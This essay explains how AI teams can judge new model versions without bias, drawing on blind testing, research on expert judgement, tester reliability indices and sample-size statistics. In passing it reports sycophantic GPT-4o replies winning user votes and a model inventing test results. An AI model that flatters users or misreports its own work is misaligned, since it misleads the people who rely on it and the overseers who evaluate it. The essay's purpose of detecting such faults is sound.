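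The participants then used the model for at least five minutes on each of three tasks. They tried to reproduce a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. They rated the model before and after, and GPT-5 scored their work.

Before using the model, people who expected it to be stronger than it was gave its intelligence an average rating of 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a weaker one gave it 4.79. The gap narrowed after use but didn't close. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used, and how the model had been described had no clear effect.

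The remaining gap is more striking than it looks, because the two groups didn't use equally good models. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two-thirds of the people given an inflated description were using the weakest model in its family, and two-thirds of those given a modest description were using the strongest. Accurate judges would have rated the modestly described models higher.

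The description also changed how people worked. In the task with the initials, those who expected a strong model sent more messages, but shorter ones, and submitted phrases closer to the model's wording. Those who expected a weak model contributed more themselves. Hands-on testers choose their own prompts, so a rumour about a version can influence which abilities they try as well as how they judge the answers.

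Experience with chatbots didn't make people less susceptible. This suggests that heavy users may not be immune, but the participants were paid online workers, not people who compare model versions for a living, and they used the model for only one session. The effect on how people worked was strongest in the last task, which was also the most open-ended. Since everyone did the tasks in the same order, the reason could be either the openness of the task or the time already spent in the session.

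Morabito and colleagues also argue that people change their opinion of a model because of how the experience felt, not because of what they produced. Improvements in people's ratings of the model correlated with feeling more capable and having their expectations met, but hardly at all with the scores for their work. This claim is less certain because the scores were noisy. Human raters agreed only weakly with one another about the quality of the work, and GPT-5 agreed with them about as weakly. Noisy scores would correlate poorly with people's ratings of the model even if people were responding to real quality.

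*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) used only a star rating as the false information. Participants in Britain chose between two chatbots, one rated five stars for performance and the other three, but both were GPT-4o mini. Among the 173 people who also saw an energy label, 68 chose the three-star model, which was labelled more efficient. Their median satisfaction was 5.33, against 6.00 for those who chose the five-star model, and they also rated the quality lower. However, the stars may not explain the whole difference, because people who care enough about energy to give up two stars may also be harder to please.

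Labels can influence judgement even when people only read a text. Sun, Wu and colleagues found in *Label Effects* that people trusted the same information more when it was labelled as written by a human rather than an AI. AI judges, which many teams use to save testers' time, had the same bias. They also respond to model names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rated texts under true and false labels. Their ratings of how informative a text was rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when it falsely carried the judge's own name. A team that uses AI judges should therefore hide version names from them too.

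Together, these experiments make it quite likely that staff who have heard a new version is a big step forward will rate it higher than they otherwise would. We don't know how large this bias is among experienced testers, but a company could measure it. It could tell staff that each of them will get either the new version or the old one for a day, without saying who gets which, and then ask each person whether the model has improved. If 40% of the people with the old version report an improvement, that 40% is due to expectation and chance, so the share among people with the new version has to be clearly higher to be evidence of a real improvement. This involves no deception, because staff would know about the arrangement in advance, as patients in drug trials do.

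### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

People know when they are using AI, so a blind comparison can't measure how much time it saves. METR randomly chose which tasks developers could do with AI and compared how long the tasks took. In its first trial, which used the tools of early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in their own projects, as Dubach summarises. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

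A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, and felt as if it had taken about 80. These people knew their projects well and had just done the work, but they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. They may have judged each of the AI's answers correctly but not added up the minutes they spent writing prompts, waiting and fixing mistakes.

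In a newer trial, the estimates no longer show a slowdown. METR (2026) began the trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part before (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new participants (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the trial was missing some of the people who expected the most from AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

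Based on conversations with participants, METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. Models have improved much since then, so neither trial is a good guide to how current ones affect productivity. The developers' belief that AI made them faster was wrong in early 2025 but probably right by 2026. If they felt faster in both years, METR couldn't have used that feeling alone to determine when AI began to speed them up.

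Missing tasks can also distort a team's comparison of a new model version with the old one. If the team asks for volunteers to go back to the old version for a day, the people who benefit most from the new one may refuse or save their hardest work for later. The new version will then look less useful than it is. Assigning versions at random after people have committed to particular tasks avoids part of this problem.

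### What a pair of single replies can't show

Almost all the blind comparisons above used short exchanges, which don't reveal some important qualities of a model. The colleague who said that the new version gives up on long jobs could vote on a hundred pairs of short answers without seeing it happen. Several fans of GPT-4.5 made a similar point in its defence. Aaron Ng, who had a two-day conversation with the model, told sceptics, "Talk to it long enough and you will agree." He may have been right, but people who dislike a model rarely talk to it for two days, so most who do will have liked it from the start. Another user compared judging a model to hiring, where the employer learns how good someone is only after a few months.

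Some dangers also develop only over many turns. VentureBeat mentions a 47-year-old man who spent more than 300 hours with ChatGPT and became convinced he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Perhaps no single reply in those conversations would have looked alarming beside another model's. A slightly encouraging answer may win a blind vote, as OpenAI found when users preferred the flattering version of GPT-4o.

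Trust also takes time to develop. A developer who has caught a model inventing a test result will check its work more carefully for weeks, while one who has never caught it doing so may stop checking. Either habit affects how useful the model is. Someone voting blind between two replies doesn't rely on either, and may never find out which one was wrong.

A team can run a blind comparison over a longer period by hiding the version name in the product. Each tester would use one version for a week and the other for the next, in random order, and note what went wrong. This takes two weeks, and five testers could still detect only a large difference. But the team could check a complaint about long jobs without the testers knowing which version they were using.

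Testers may still recognise a version by its speed or its habits. Willison found GPT-4.5 strangely slow and waited 112 seconds for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, so he would probably not have mistaken it for GPT-4o. The team could delay the faster version's replies, but that would hide an advantage that users care about. It is easier to ask the testers at the end of each week which version they think they had and how they could tell. If nearly all of them guess correctly, the test wasn't blind, and the team should treat their ratings like impressions from people who knew which version they were using.

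## How to find testers whose judgement is reliable

Hiding the version names protects testers from their own expectations, but it doesn't make them good judges. Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust the intuition of experienced people. Gary Klein admired it because he had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan that worked. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how badly intuition can fail. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they agreed most of the time when they compared their evidence, though they had expected to disagree.

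### Regularity and feedback

Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The cues a person notices must reliably predict what happens next, and the person must have had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive, and they soon learn whether they were right. People who pick shares don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so even decades of practice teach them little.

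People without skill also have intuitions, and these feel just as convincing to them. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt no less certain about the next candidate. A tester's confidence is therefore a poor reason to trust their judgement.

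AI models are predictable up to a point. A version that abandons 30% of long jobs will keep doing so, and Kahneman and Klein don't think chance alone prevents people from developing skill, since poker players do develop it. But companies replace their models every few months. A tester may learn that one model's reports sound especially confident about a fix when it hasn't run the tests, then find that the next version's reports sound confident about everything. Good checking habits, such as opening the web page that the model has supposedly repaired, probably stay useful for longer than knowledge of one model's quirks.

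How much feedback testers get on their judgements depends on their work. A programmer who runs the model's code learns within minutes whether it works, but the team wants to know whether the new version fails more often than the old one, and one answer can't show that. A colleague who finds the new version curt gets no feedback unless somebody compares a batch of old and new replies and passes on the result.

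Testers can also create evidence that seems to confirm their mistaken beliefs. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a physician in the early 20th century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave patients the disease. Similarly, a tester who believes that a version can't handle long jobs may keep interrupting it, and the interruptions may make it fail.

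Few people are expert in everything their job involves. Kahneman and Klein cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges and people who select staff. Choosing a model after a day's use is a little like choosing an employee after an interview, so testers may also do it poorly. Auditors appeared on both lists, perhaps because they judge hard figures well and signs of fraud much less well. A team should therefore assess each tester's reliability separately for each subject. An engineer who is nearly always right about the model's code may be no better than anyone else at judging how it talks to an upset customer.

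### Judges who meet the same thing twice

A simple way to check a judge's reliability is to have them score the same thing more than once without telling them. *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) analysed four years of such tests, with 65 to 70 expert judges a year. Each panel of four judges received 30 wines, including three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold.

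The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. If the same is true of people who test AI models, their complaints deserve somewhat more weight than their praise. A team could easily check whether its testers repeat their low ratings more reliably than their high ones.

People who know what to look for can still judge poorly if they are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. The researcher built a formula for each clinician that imitated how they weighed the scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula weighs the scales the same way every time. A tester with good but uneven judgement might do better with a short written list of things to check.

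Checking a tester's consistency is harder with text than with wine, because a tester who reads the same reply on Monday and Tuesday will remember it. The team would have to wait a few weeks and hide the old reply in a large batch. They could instead show a new reply from the same version, but if the tester rates it lower, the tester may be inconsistent or the new reply may really be worse.

### What training does for listeners

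Audio engineers have measured how much practice can improve people's judgement. In *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003), Sean Olive, who ran listening tests for the audio company Harman, compared 12 trained listeners with 256 untrained ones over 18 months. In a double-blind test, everyone listened to four pieces of music on the same four loudspeakers and rated the loudspeakers on an 11-point scale. An automatic device moved each loudspeaker into the same position, so that its place in the room couldn't affect the ratings.

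Olive scored each listener with an F-statistic, which rises when a listener rates different loudspeakers differently and falls when the listener rates the same loudspeaker inconsistently. *Differences in Performances of Trained Versus Untrained Listeners* (Olive, 2008) reports that, among the untrained groups, audio retailers averaged 35% of the trained listeners' average score, professional audio reviewers 20%, marketing and sales staff 10%, and college students 4%. The students tended to give all four loudspeakers similar, very high ratings.

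The reviewers' score is a reason to be wary of choosing testers by reputation. Reviewers publish opinions about sound for a living, but they may never find out when they mishear something. The comparison favours the trained panel, whose members had practised this kind of task, and a reader of Olive's blog pointed out that it left out musicians and sound engineers, but the gap is still large. Olive mentions that some researchers say one trained listener is statistically worth eight or more untrained ones.

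Harman's training software adds known distortions to music, teaches listeners to identify and rate them, and gives constant feedback. Olive (2009) explains that the company uses the scores to choose its most discriminating and reliable listeners. The training thus creates the conditions that Kahneman and Klein describe, which ordinary listening rarely provides. *A Method For Training Listeners and Selecting Program For Listening Tests* (Olive, 2010) reports that the training also unexpectedly showed which pieces of music best reveal common distortions.

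An AI company could train its testers in much the same way. Anthropic's three Claude Code faults from the spring of 2026 would make good exercises because the company knows what caused each one. A trainer could reintroduce one of them, such as the bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and ask testers to work out what is wrong. The trainer would then tell them the answer while they still remember the session. After a few rounds, the team would know which testers notice which faults and which tasks reveal them.

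### How the audio standard screens listeners

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has a strict procedure for finding faults that most people wouldn't hear. In ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), a listener switches freely between three recordings, A, B and C, and knows that A is the original. Either B or C is also the original, and the other is the processed version under test. The listener grades how much B and C each differ from A, on a scale from 5.0 (imperceptible) to 1.0 (very annoying).

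For each comparison, the analyst subtracts the hidden original's grade from the processed version's. If a listener gives the original 5.0 and the processed version 4.2, the difference is −0.8. A guessing listener's differences will average about zero, because they will mark down the original as often as the processed version. A listener who hears the fault will have a clearly negative average. The analyst applies a statistical test to each listener's differences and may leave out anyone who seems to have been guessing.

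ITU says that it is "never justifiable" to exclude people because their grades differ from the group's average. The person who disagrees may be the only one who heard the fault. ITU also advises checking listeners' skill without the faults that nearly everyone hears, since these make everyone look expert. It warns that a listener who was good enough for one test may not be good enough for the next. Listeners should train together in groups of about three and discuss the faults, but for the most demanding tests they grade alone. Sessions last no more than 20 to 30 minutes because tired listeners judge badly. Staff who judge a model after using it all day are working under much worse conditions.

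A team could adapt the procedure by showing a tester a labelled answer from the old version, then two unlabelled answers to the same request, one from each version, and asking which of the two came from the old version. Someone who only guesses will get 15 or more out of 20 right about 2% of the time, so a tester who scores that high has almost certainly noticed a difference, even if only in the formatting. A tester who gets ten right may still have a valid complaint about long sessions, but not about the kind of answer tested.

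The comparison with audio has an important weakness, because a sound engineer wants the processed recording to be identical to the original and counts any difference as a fault, while a company wants its new model to differ from the old one. A tester who passes this test may therefore still be wrong about which version is better.

ITU also keeps quick checks separate from full tests. It has a different standard for early selection, whose 1997 edition, *Pre-selection methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments*, has a section on using small numbers of expert listeners.

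### Do articulate people judge better?

Cat Wu chooses her five trusted people partly because they can explain what is good or bad about a model. But psychologists have found reasons to doubt that someone who explains a judgement well has judged well.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which researchers knew what had influenced people and could compare it with the reasons people gave. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their judgements. Someone who explains a preference gives a cause that seems plausible. The explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible, and otherwise wrong. A tester who calls a version careless may really be annoyed by its slow replies, but one who complains that it deleted a file has probably identified the real reason for the complaint.

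One experiment they describe is directly relevant to comparing a new version with memories of an old one. Participants wrote essays against their own views, and some changed their minds as a result. When the researchers asked these people what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had always held their new view. A tester who slowly gets used to a model's style could also sincerely say they liked it from the start. A rating written down on the first day would show the change.

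Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper was influential but probably went too far. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, a review ten years later argued that it is hard to devise clear tests of people's access to their own thinking, and Wilson admitted in 2002 that the paper's claims were too sweeping. Shanks and Newell's *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making* questions the broader belief that unconscious influences often bias decisions.

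More worryingly for a team, explaining a judgement may make it worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams and compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), compared with 0.11 for those who had given reasons.

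Wilson and Schooler suggest that people who look for reasons focus on what is easy to put into words, such as how chunky a jam is, and base their rating on that. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Some rated every feature of every course, which made them see less difference between the courses. Long forms may have the same effect on testers, so two versions that felt quite different may look alike if a team asks for scores on ten qualities before the overall verdict.

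The MIT Press Reader lists several reasons to be cautious about the jam experiment. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have relied on faded or mixed-up memories. In an early version, people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings agreed better with the experts', but only five people took part. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written. And a student who disagrees with the experts isn't necessarily wrong about which jam they enjoy.

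Attempts to repeat related findings have had mixed results. Some researchers claimed that people make better complex decisions when they are distracted from thinking. According to the MIT Press Reader, many others couldn't reproduce this, and in an experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option however they made the decision. A separate line of research began in 1990 with a staged bank robbery. People who had described the robber in writing were worse at picking him out of a line-up. Schooler, one of the original researchers, discusses a large replication in which the results depended on when people wrote the description (Schooler, 2014). Earlier studies had suggested that writing a description does the most harm after a delay and immediately before the line-up.

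Testers' explanations are still worth collecting, but the evidence suggests asking for them after the testers have made their choice. A tester can choose between two answers and then explain the choice straight away, while both answers are still on the screen. That way, the explanation can't affect the choice, and the tester doesn't have to rely on memory.

Testers with a good vocabulary for what they notice may also judge more reliably. The MIT Press Reader suggests that expert tasters, such as wine connoisseurs, can explain their preferences because they have learned words for subtle distinctions. Olive (2010) reports that trained listeners are more discriminating than untrained ones and describe what they hear in precise, quantitative terms. In both cases, people learned the words together with the differences they refer to. A tester who has only picked up the vocabulary of AI reviews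 could sound just as precise without noticing the differences.

Some excellent judges can't easily explain their judgements. The nurses couldn't say how they recognised infections when researchers first asked them. The researchers then asked about particular babies and found a range of signs, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers later turned the findings into a training programme for new nurses. If a colleague says only that a version "feels off", a team could similarly open the colleague's last three sessions and ask where the feeling began. This takes longer than talking to articulate testers, but it may reveal a fault that nobody has a word for yet.

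A tester's clear description of a fault is useful even if the tester is a poor judge of which version is best. Suppose a tester ranks the new version last because it stops checking its work after the third file. Reruns may confirm the fault, but a blind comparison may still show that most users prefer the new version because it makes fewer mistakes. The tester's ranking was wrong, but the team has found a real fault that it can fix. Teams can therefore ask articulate testers for things to investigate, and get rankings from those whose judgement has proved reliable when measured.

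### Measuring discrimination and consistency

A team that wants to measure reliability usually has no answer key, since nobody knows the correct rating for a version's tone. Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, explain a score that doesn't need one. A good judge gives different ratings to things that differ (*discrimination*) and similar ratings to the same thing on different occasions (*consistency*). The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, divides discrimination by inconsistency:

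CWS = mean square between versions ÷ mean square between repeated ratings

A mean square measures how spread out numbers are. The calculation is the same as for an ordinary F-statistic, so it closely resembles how Olive scored his listeners.

Suppose four versions of a model have each answered the same requests. Three testers rate each version's answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which version wrote them. A few weeks later, they rate the same answers again.

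| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tester A, first round | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | |
| Tester A, second round | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 28 |
| Tester B, first round | 4 | 8 | 5 | 7 | |
| Tester B, second round | 7 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Tester C, first round | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | |
| Tester C, second round | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 28 |

Tester A's average ratings for the four versions are 3, 5.5, 6 and 7.5, and the overall average is 5.5. The squared distances from the overall average are 6.25, 0, 0.25 and 4, which add up to 10.5. Each version has two ratings, so the sum is doubled to 21. Dividing by 3 (one less than the number of versions) gives a mean square between versions of 7.

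Tester A's two ratings of each version differ by 0, 1, 0 and 1. The squares of these differences, each divided by 2, add up to 1. Dividing by the four versions gives an inconsistency of 0.25, so the index is 7 ÷ 0.25 = 28.

Tester B's ratings are inconsistent between rounds, although in either round alone they look as decisive as Tester A's. The versions' average ratings are 5.5, 6.5, 6.5 and 5.5, so close that the mean square between versions is only about 0.67. The two ratings of each version differ by 3, which gives an inconsistency of 4.5. The index is 0.67 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.15. Tester B appeared to strongly prefer version 2 to version 1 in the first round, but reversed that preference in the second.

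With so few ratings, the index is imprecise. Someone who rates four versions twice at random will score above 6.6 about one time in 20. If a team tests five people who are all guessing, the chance that at least one scores that high is 23% (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23). If Tester A had repeated the first-round ratings exactly, the index would have been infinite, although the tester would have been only slightly more consistent. More versions and more rounds make the index steadier.

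Tester C has the same score as Tester A but ranks the versions in reverse order. Perhaps Tester C likes long answers and the users want short ones. Weiss and colleagues describe a high score as necessary but not sufficient for good judgement, because a person can respond consistently to something irrelevant. A tester who enjoys flattery could have scored very well on versions of GPT-4o in April 2025 by always preferring the most sycophantic one.

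Weiss and colleagues tested how well the index reflects real skill by using tasks with known correct results. They had 20 students estimate sums and products in their heads under time pressure, and 12 experienced golfers putt towards a target. They ranked the participants by the index, which ignores the correct results, and by accuracy. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for golf. The index is therefore a partial guide to accuracy, but a team that used it to choose between two people would often pick the less accurate one.

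Agreement with the group's average was a better guide to accuracy in both experiments, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.89. The golfers were all aiming at the same target, so their errors tended to cancel out. People who test a model may want different things from it, or may have picked up the same opinion from each other, and then agreement is a much weaker sign of who is right. The result is therefore compatible with ITU's rule against excluding people who disagree with the average.

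In another test, the index failed to pick out the expected experts. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate how risky weather conditions would be for a flight. Scores did not differ significantly between the three groups and were unrelated to flight experience. The index may have missed the pilots' skill, or flying may not teach people to rate written scenarios. Weiss and colleagues themselves warn against treating experience as expertise. The same two kinds of explanation are possible when a team's most senior tester gets a mediocre score, and the team needs some questions with known answers to decide between them.

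### Questions with known answers

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer *seed questions*. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 90%. The method gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true value about as often as they claim and are narrow enough to be useful.

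A team could draw seed questions from a model's past results. For example, it could let testers use last month's version for an hour and ask how many of 50 long jobs that version finished. A tester who answers "between 0 and 50" is always right but unhelpful. One whose 90% ranges contain the true number only four times in ten is far too confident, however well they explain their reasoning.

Some testers may have scored well by luck. If 40 employees guess at random whether each of three new versions is better or worse than the last, about five of them will be right all three times (40 ÷ 2³ = 5), and a manager could easily mistake them for the company's most perceptive people. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) uses data from 49 studies to examine the hypothesis that differences between experts are random and don't last, by scrambling the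 expert panels at random and scoring the results. A team could do the same by shuffling the answers to each question among its testers and repeating this a thousand times. If the best real tester rarely beats the best "tester" in the shuffled data, the team has no good evidence that anyone on its panel deserves extra weight.

A more direct approach is to tell testers in advance that some comparisons will be between two identical versions and that others will include a version with a deliberate fault, then count each tester's hits and false alarms. Suppose one tester reports a decline in eight of ten faulty cases and one of ten identical ones, while another reports a decline in nine of the faulty cases and seven of the identical ones. The second tester finds one more fault but also complains about most of the identical pairs, so the team learns very little from this tester's complaints. The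 first tester is eight times as likely to complain when there is a fault as when there isn't.

The planted faults should be about as serious as those the team fears missing. If the model starts answering in the wrong language, everyone will notice, and ITU's advice about easy faults applies. The main limitation is that people can only plant faults they have thought of, and nobody at OpenAI would have thought to plant a fondness for goblins. A tester who does badly with planted faults may still be the first to notice a strange new habit in the model, so the team should keep reading that tester's comments even if it gives their rankings little weight.

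### A record of past remarks

Keeping a record of which ordinary remarks turned out to be right takes almost no time, unlike using planted versions. If each entry names the tester as well as the version, the harness and the exact claim, the team can also use the record to compare testers. The record should also include how often each tester makes remarks too vague to be proved right or wrong, such as "worse vibes", rather than claims that can be checked, such as "gives up on jobs longer than an hour".

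After a year, the record might show that reruns confirmed 12 of one tester's 15 claims about code but only two of eight about tone. The team would then know to trust this person more on code than on tone, which they couldn't have learned from an overall score of 14 out of 23. Small numbers still need caution, because a tester with three confirmed claims out of three isn't clearly better than one with 12 out of 15.

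If the team checks only remarks from people it already trusts, they will collect all the confirmed claims, and nobody will discover that a quiet colleague in customer support was right more often. Checking a random sample of everyone's remarks, even one in five, gives the others a fair chance. The team should also note who used a version heavily and failed to report a fault that later came to light, because otherwise a tester who reports only obvious problems will have an excellent record.

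The record also gives testers feedback if the team shows them their results. The colleague who found the new version curt would learn within a day or two whether its replies had really become shorter or colder. Regular feedback of this kind gives testers a chance to improve, which many otherwise lack. However, they may also learn to report only what is easy to confirm, so it helps to tell them that specific remarks are welcome even if they turn out to be wrong.

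### Whether testers resemble users

A tester can be discriminating and consistent and still want something different from the people who will use the model. *Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?* (Olive, 2008) found that trained and untrained groups ranked four loudspeakers in essentially the same order, although the trained listeners gave lower ratings. Even the students, who individually hardly distinguished between the loudspeakers, broadly agreed as a group with the trained panel. Olive concluded that a company can safely use trained listeners' preferences to predict those of ordinary customers.

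Finding reliable testers is probably harder for AI models than for loudspeakers. The loudspeakers people liked best also reproduced all frequencies most evenly, so there was nearly a single standard of quality. People use chatbots for help with tax forms, for company and for writing code, and the best version for one purpose may not be the best for another. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many technical users were pleased, but people who had relied on the old model for comfort were upset. A panel of engineers could not have represented both groups, however skilled they were at judging models.

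The ITU is more cautious than Olive. It says its expert listeners' results are not primarily meant to apply to the general public and, strictly, hold only for the people who took part. It uses experts because a short test is enough for them to find the small faults that customers might notice after using a system for a long time. By the same reasoning, a company can rely on its most discriminating testers to detect changes, but it has to ask users whether those changes bother them.

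The company can also check how well its testers represent users by repeating Olive's comparison. It would give the same 50 blind pairs of answers to its testers and to samples of users from each main group, such as programmers, students and people who mostly want to chat. If the testers' choices match the programmers' but not the students', a day of staff use can help the company predict how programmers will react, but not how students will. It would have to repeat the comparison from time to time because both users and models change.

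## What a handful of testers can and cannot detect

Even good testers can judge only what the model does while they are using it. If five colleagues each have eight sessions with a new version in a day, they see 40 in total, while its users may soon have millions. Simple probability shows which faults and differences such a small sample can reveal.

### How many faults five people find

Suppose each of n testers has a probability p of running into a certain fault during the day, independently of the others. Each tester misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

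*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) fitted this formula to 11 studies in which people looked for confusing or obstructive features in products such as a word processor and a telephone banking service. On average, one person had a 31% chance of finding a given problem, so five people would find 1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84% of the problems. Nielsen later popularised the rule that five test users are enough. He and Landauer had originally estimated that, for a medium-sized project, four evaluations gave the best ratio of benefit to cost, but that as many as 16 would be worth paying for.

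Products also differ widely from the average. For a suite of office programs, p was only 0.12, so five people would find 47% of the problems. Fifteen people tested that suite and found 145 problems, but 76 of these were each found by only one person, which suggests that many more remained.

Skill also matters. On the banking service, an evaluator without special training found 22% of the problems on average, a usability specialist 41%, and a specialist who also knew that kind of product 60%. According to the fitted formula, two of the best-qualified evaluators would find about 82% of the problems, and five untrained ones 69%. The evaluators inspected a design rather than using it for their work, but the result supports Wu's preference for a few well-qualified testers.

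Critics of the five-user rule argue that p is often much lower than 0.31. Frick, Dodge and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Lewis that found a p of 0.16. At that rate, a team needs twice as many people to find 80% of the problems. Some of the early evidence also left out problems that nobody found. Fox (2015) explains that Virzi had 20 students test an electronic calendar and calculated that four or five of them would find about 80% of the problems the whole group had found.

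The most relevant study for AI models is probably one in which users chose their own tasks. In *Eight is Not Enough*, Perfetti describes 18 people who each bought CDs of their choice from an online music shop. They ran into 247 obstacles, and the first five people found only 35% of the total. If that total is the 247, those five found about 14% of the more than 600 obstacles that the researchers estimated the site had. No two people looked for the same product or shopped in the same way. Colleagues who try a new model on their own work also differ in what they do and how they do it. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* warns that the formula works poorly for open-ended exploration.

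Luck also makes a big difference. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) drew random groups from 60 people who had tested a product. Some groups of five had found 99% of the problems, while others had found only 55%. The worst group of ten had found 80%.

Even a correct average can mislead a team if some faults are much easier to see than others. Suppose half the faults in a new version have a p of 0.6 and the other half a p of 0.02. The average is 0.31, so the formula predicts that five testers would find 84% of the faults. They would find 99% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the hidden ones, or about 54% overall. Ten testers would find only 59%, because nearly all the remaining faults are hard to see.

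A team can use the overlap between its testers' lists to estimate how many faults they have missed. Let F₁ be the average number of faults on one tester's list, F₂ the average number of different faults on two testers' lists combined, and p the chance that one tester finds a given fault. Nielsen and Landauer estimate p as 2 − F₂/F₁ and the total number of faults as F₁/p. If the average tester reports four faults and the average pair seven, p is 0.25 and the total is 16, of which five testers will have found about 12. The true total is probably somewhat higher, since the method tends to underestimate it. If hardly any two testers report the same fault, the team has probably missed a lot.

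### Behaviour that rarely happens

The same formula works for sessions instead of testers. If a model does something harmful in 1% of sessions, a team that watches 200 sessions will miss it with probability 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%. If the model does it in 0.1% of sessions, that probability rises to 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%.

Doctors have the same problem with rare complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind surgeons of the "rule of three". If something hasn't happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This limit is the rate p at which n clean cases in a row would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, and e⁻³ is about 0.05, so np is about 3.

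After 200 sessions without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. After one day's 40 sessions, it could be as high as 7.5%. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the team would need 3,000 clean sessions, or 75 days of testing. These limits use the approximation 3/n, which is accurate only when n, the number of clean sessions, is above about 30. For smaller n, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% after ten clean sessions and 45% after five.

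These figures assume that testers recognise the behaviour when it happens. If they overlook it half the time, they have a 37% chance, instead of 13%, of missing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of sessions after running 200 sessions. The sessions must also resemble those of real users. Testers who never took an hour's break, for example, could not have run into the Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning.

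Seeing a behaviour once proves that it is possible but gives little information about how common it is. If it happens once in 200 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. Showing that a new version is worse than the old one is even harder. If the rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, a team needs about 2,300 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

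### How many votes a preference needs

Small preferences also take a lot of data. Let w be the true win rate, the share of blind comparisons that the better version would win in the long run. By the same standards of 80% and 5%, the number of independent comparisons needed is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(w(1 − w))) ÷ (w − 0.5))²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of success at 80%. For a win rate of 60%, the two terms in the numerator are 0.98 and 0.412. Their sum divided by 0.1 is 13.92, and the square of that is about 194.

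| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Chance that a majority of five votes picks the better version |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 84% |
| 60% | 194 | 68% |
| 57% | about 400 | 63% |
| 55% | about 780 | 59% |

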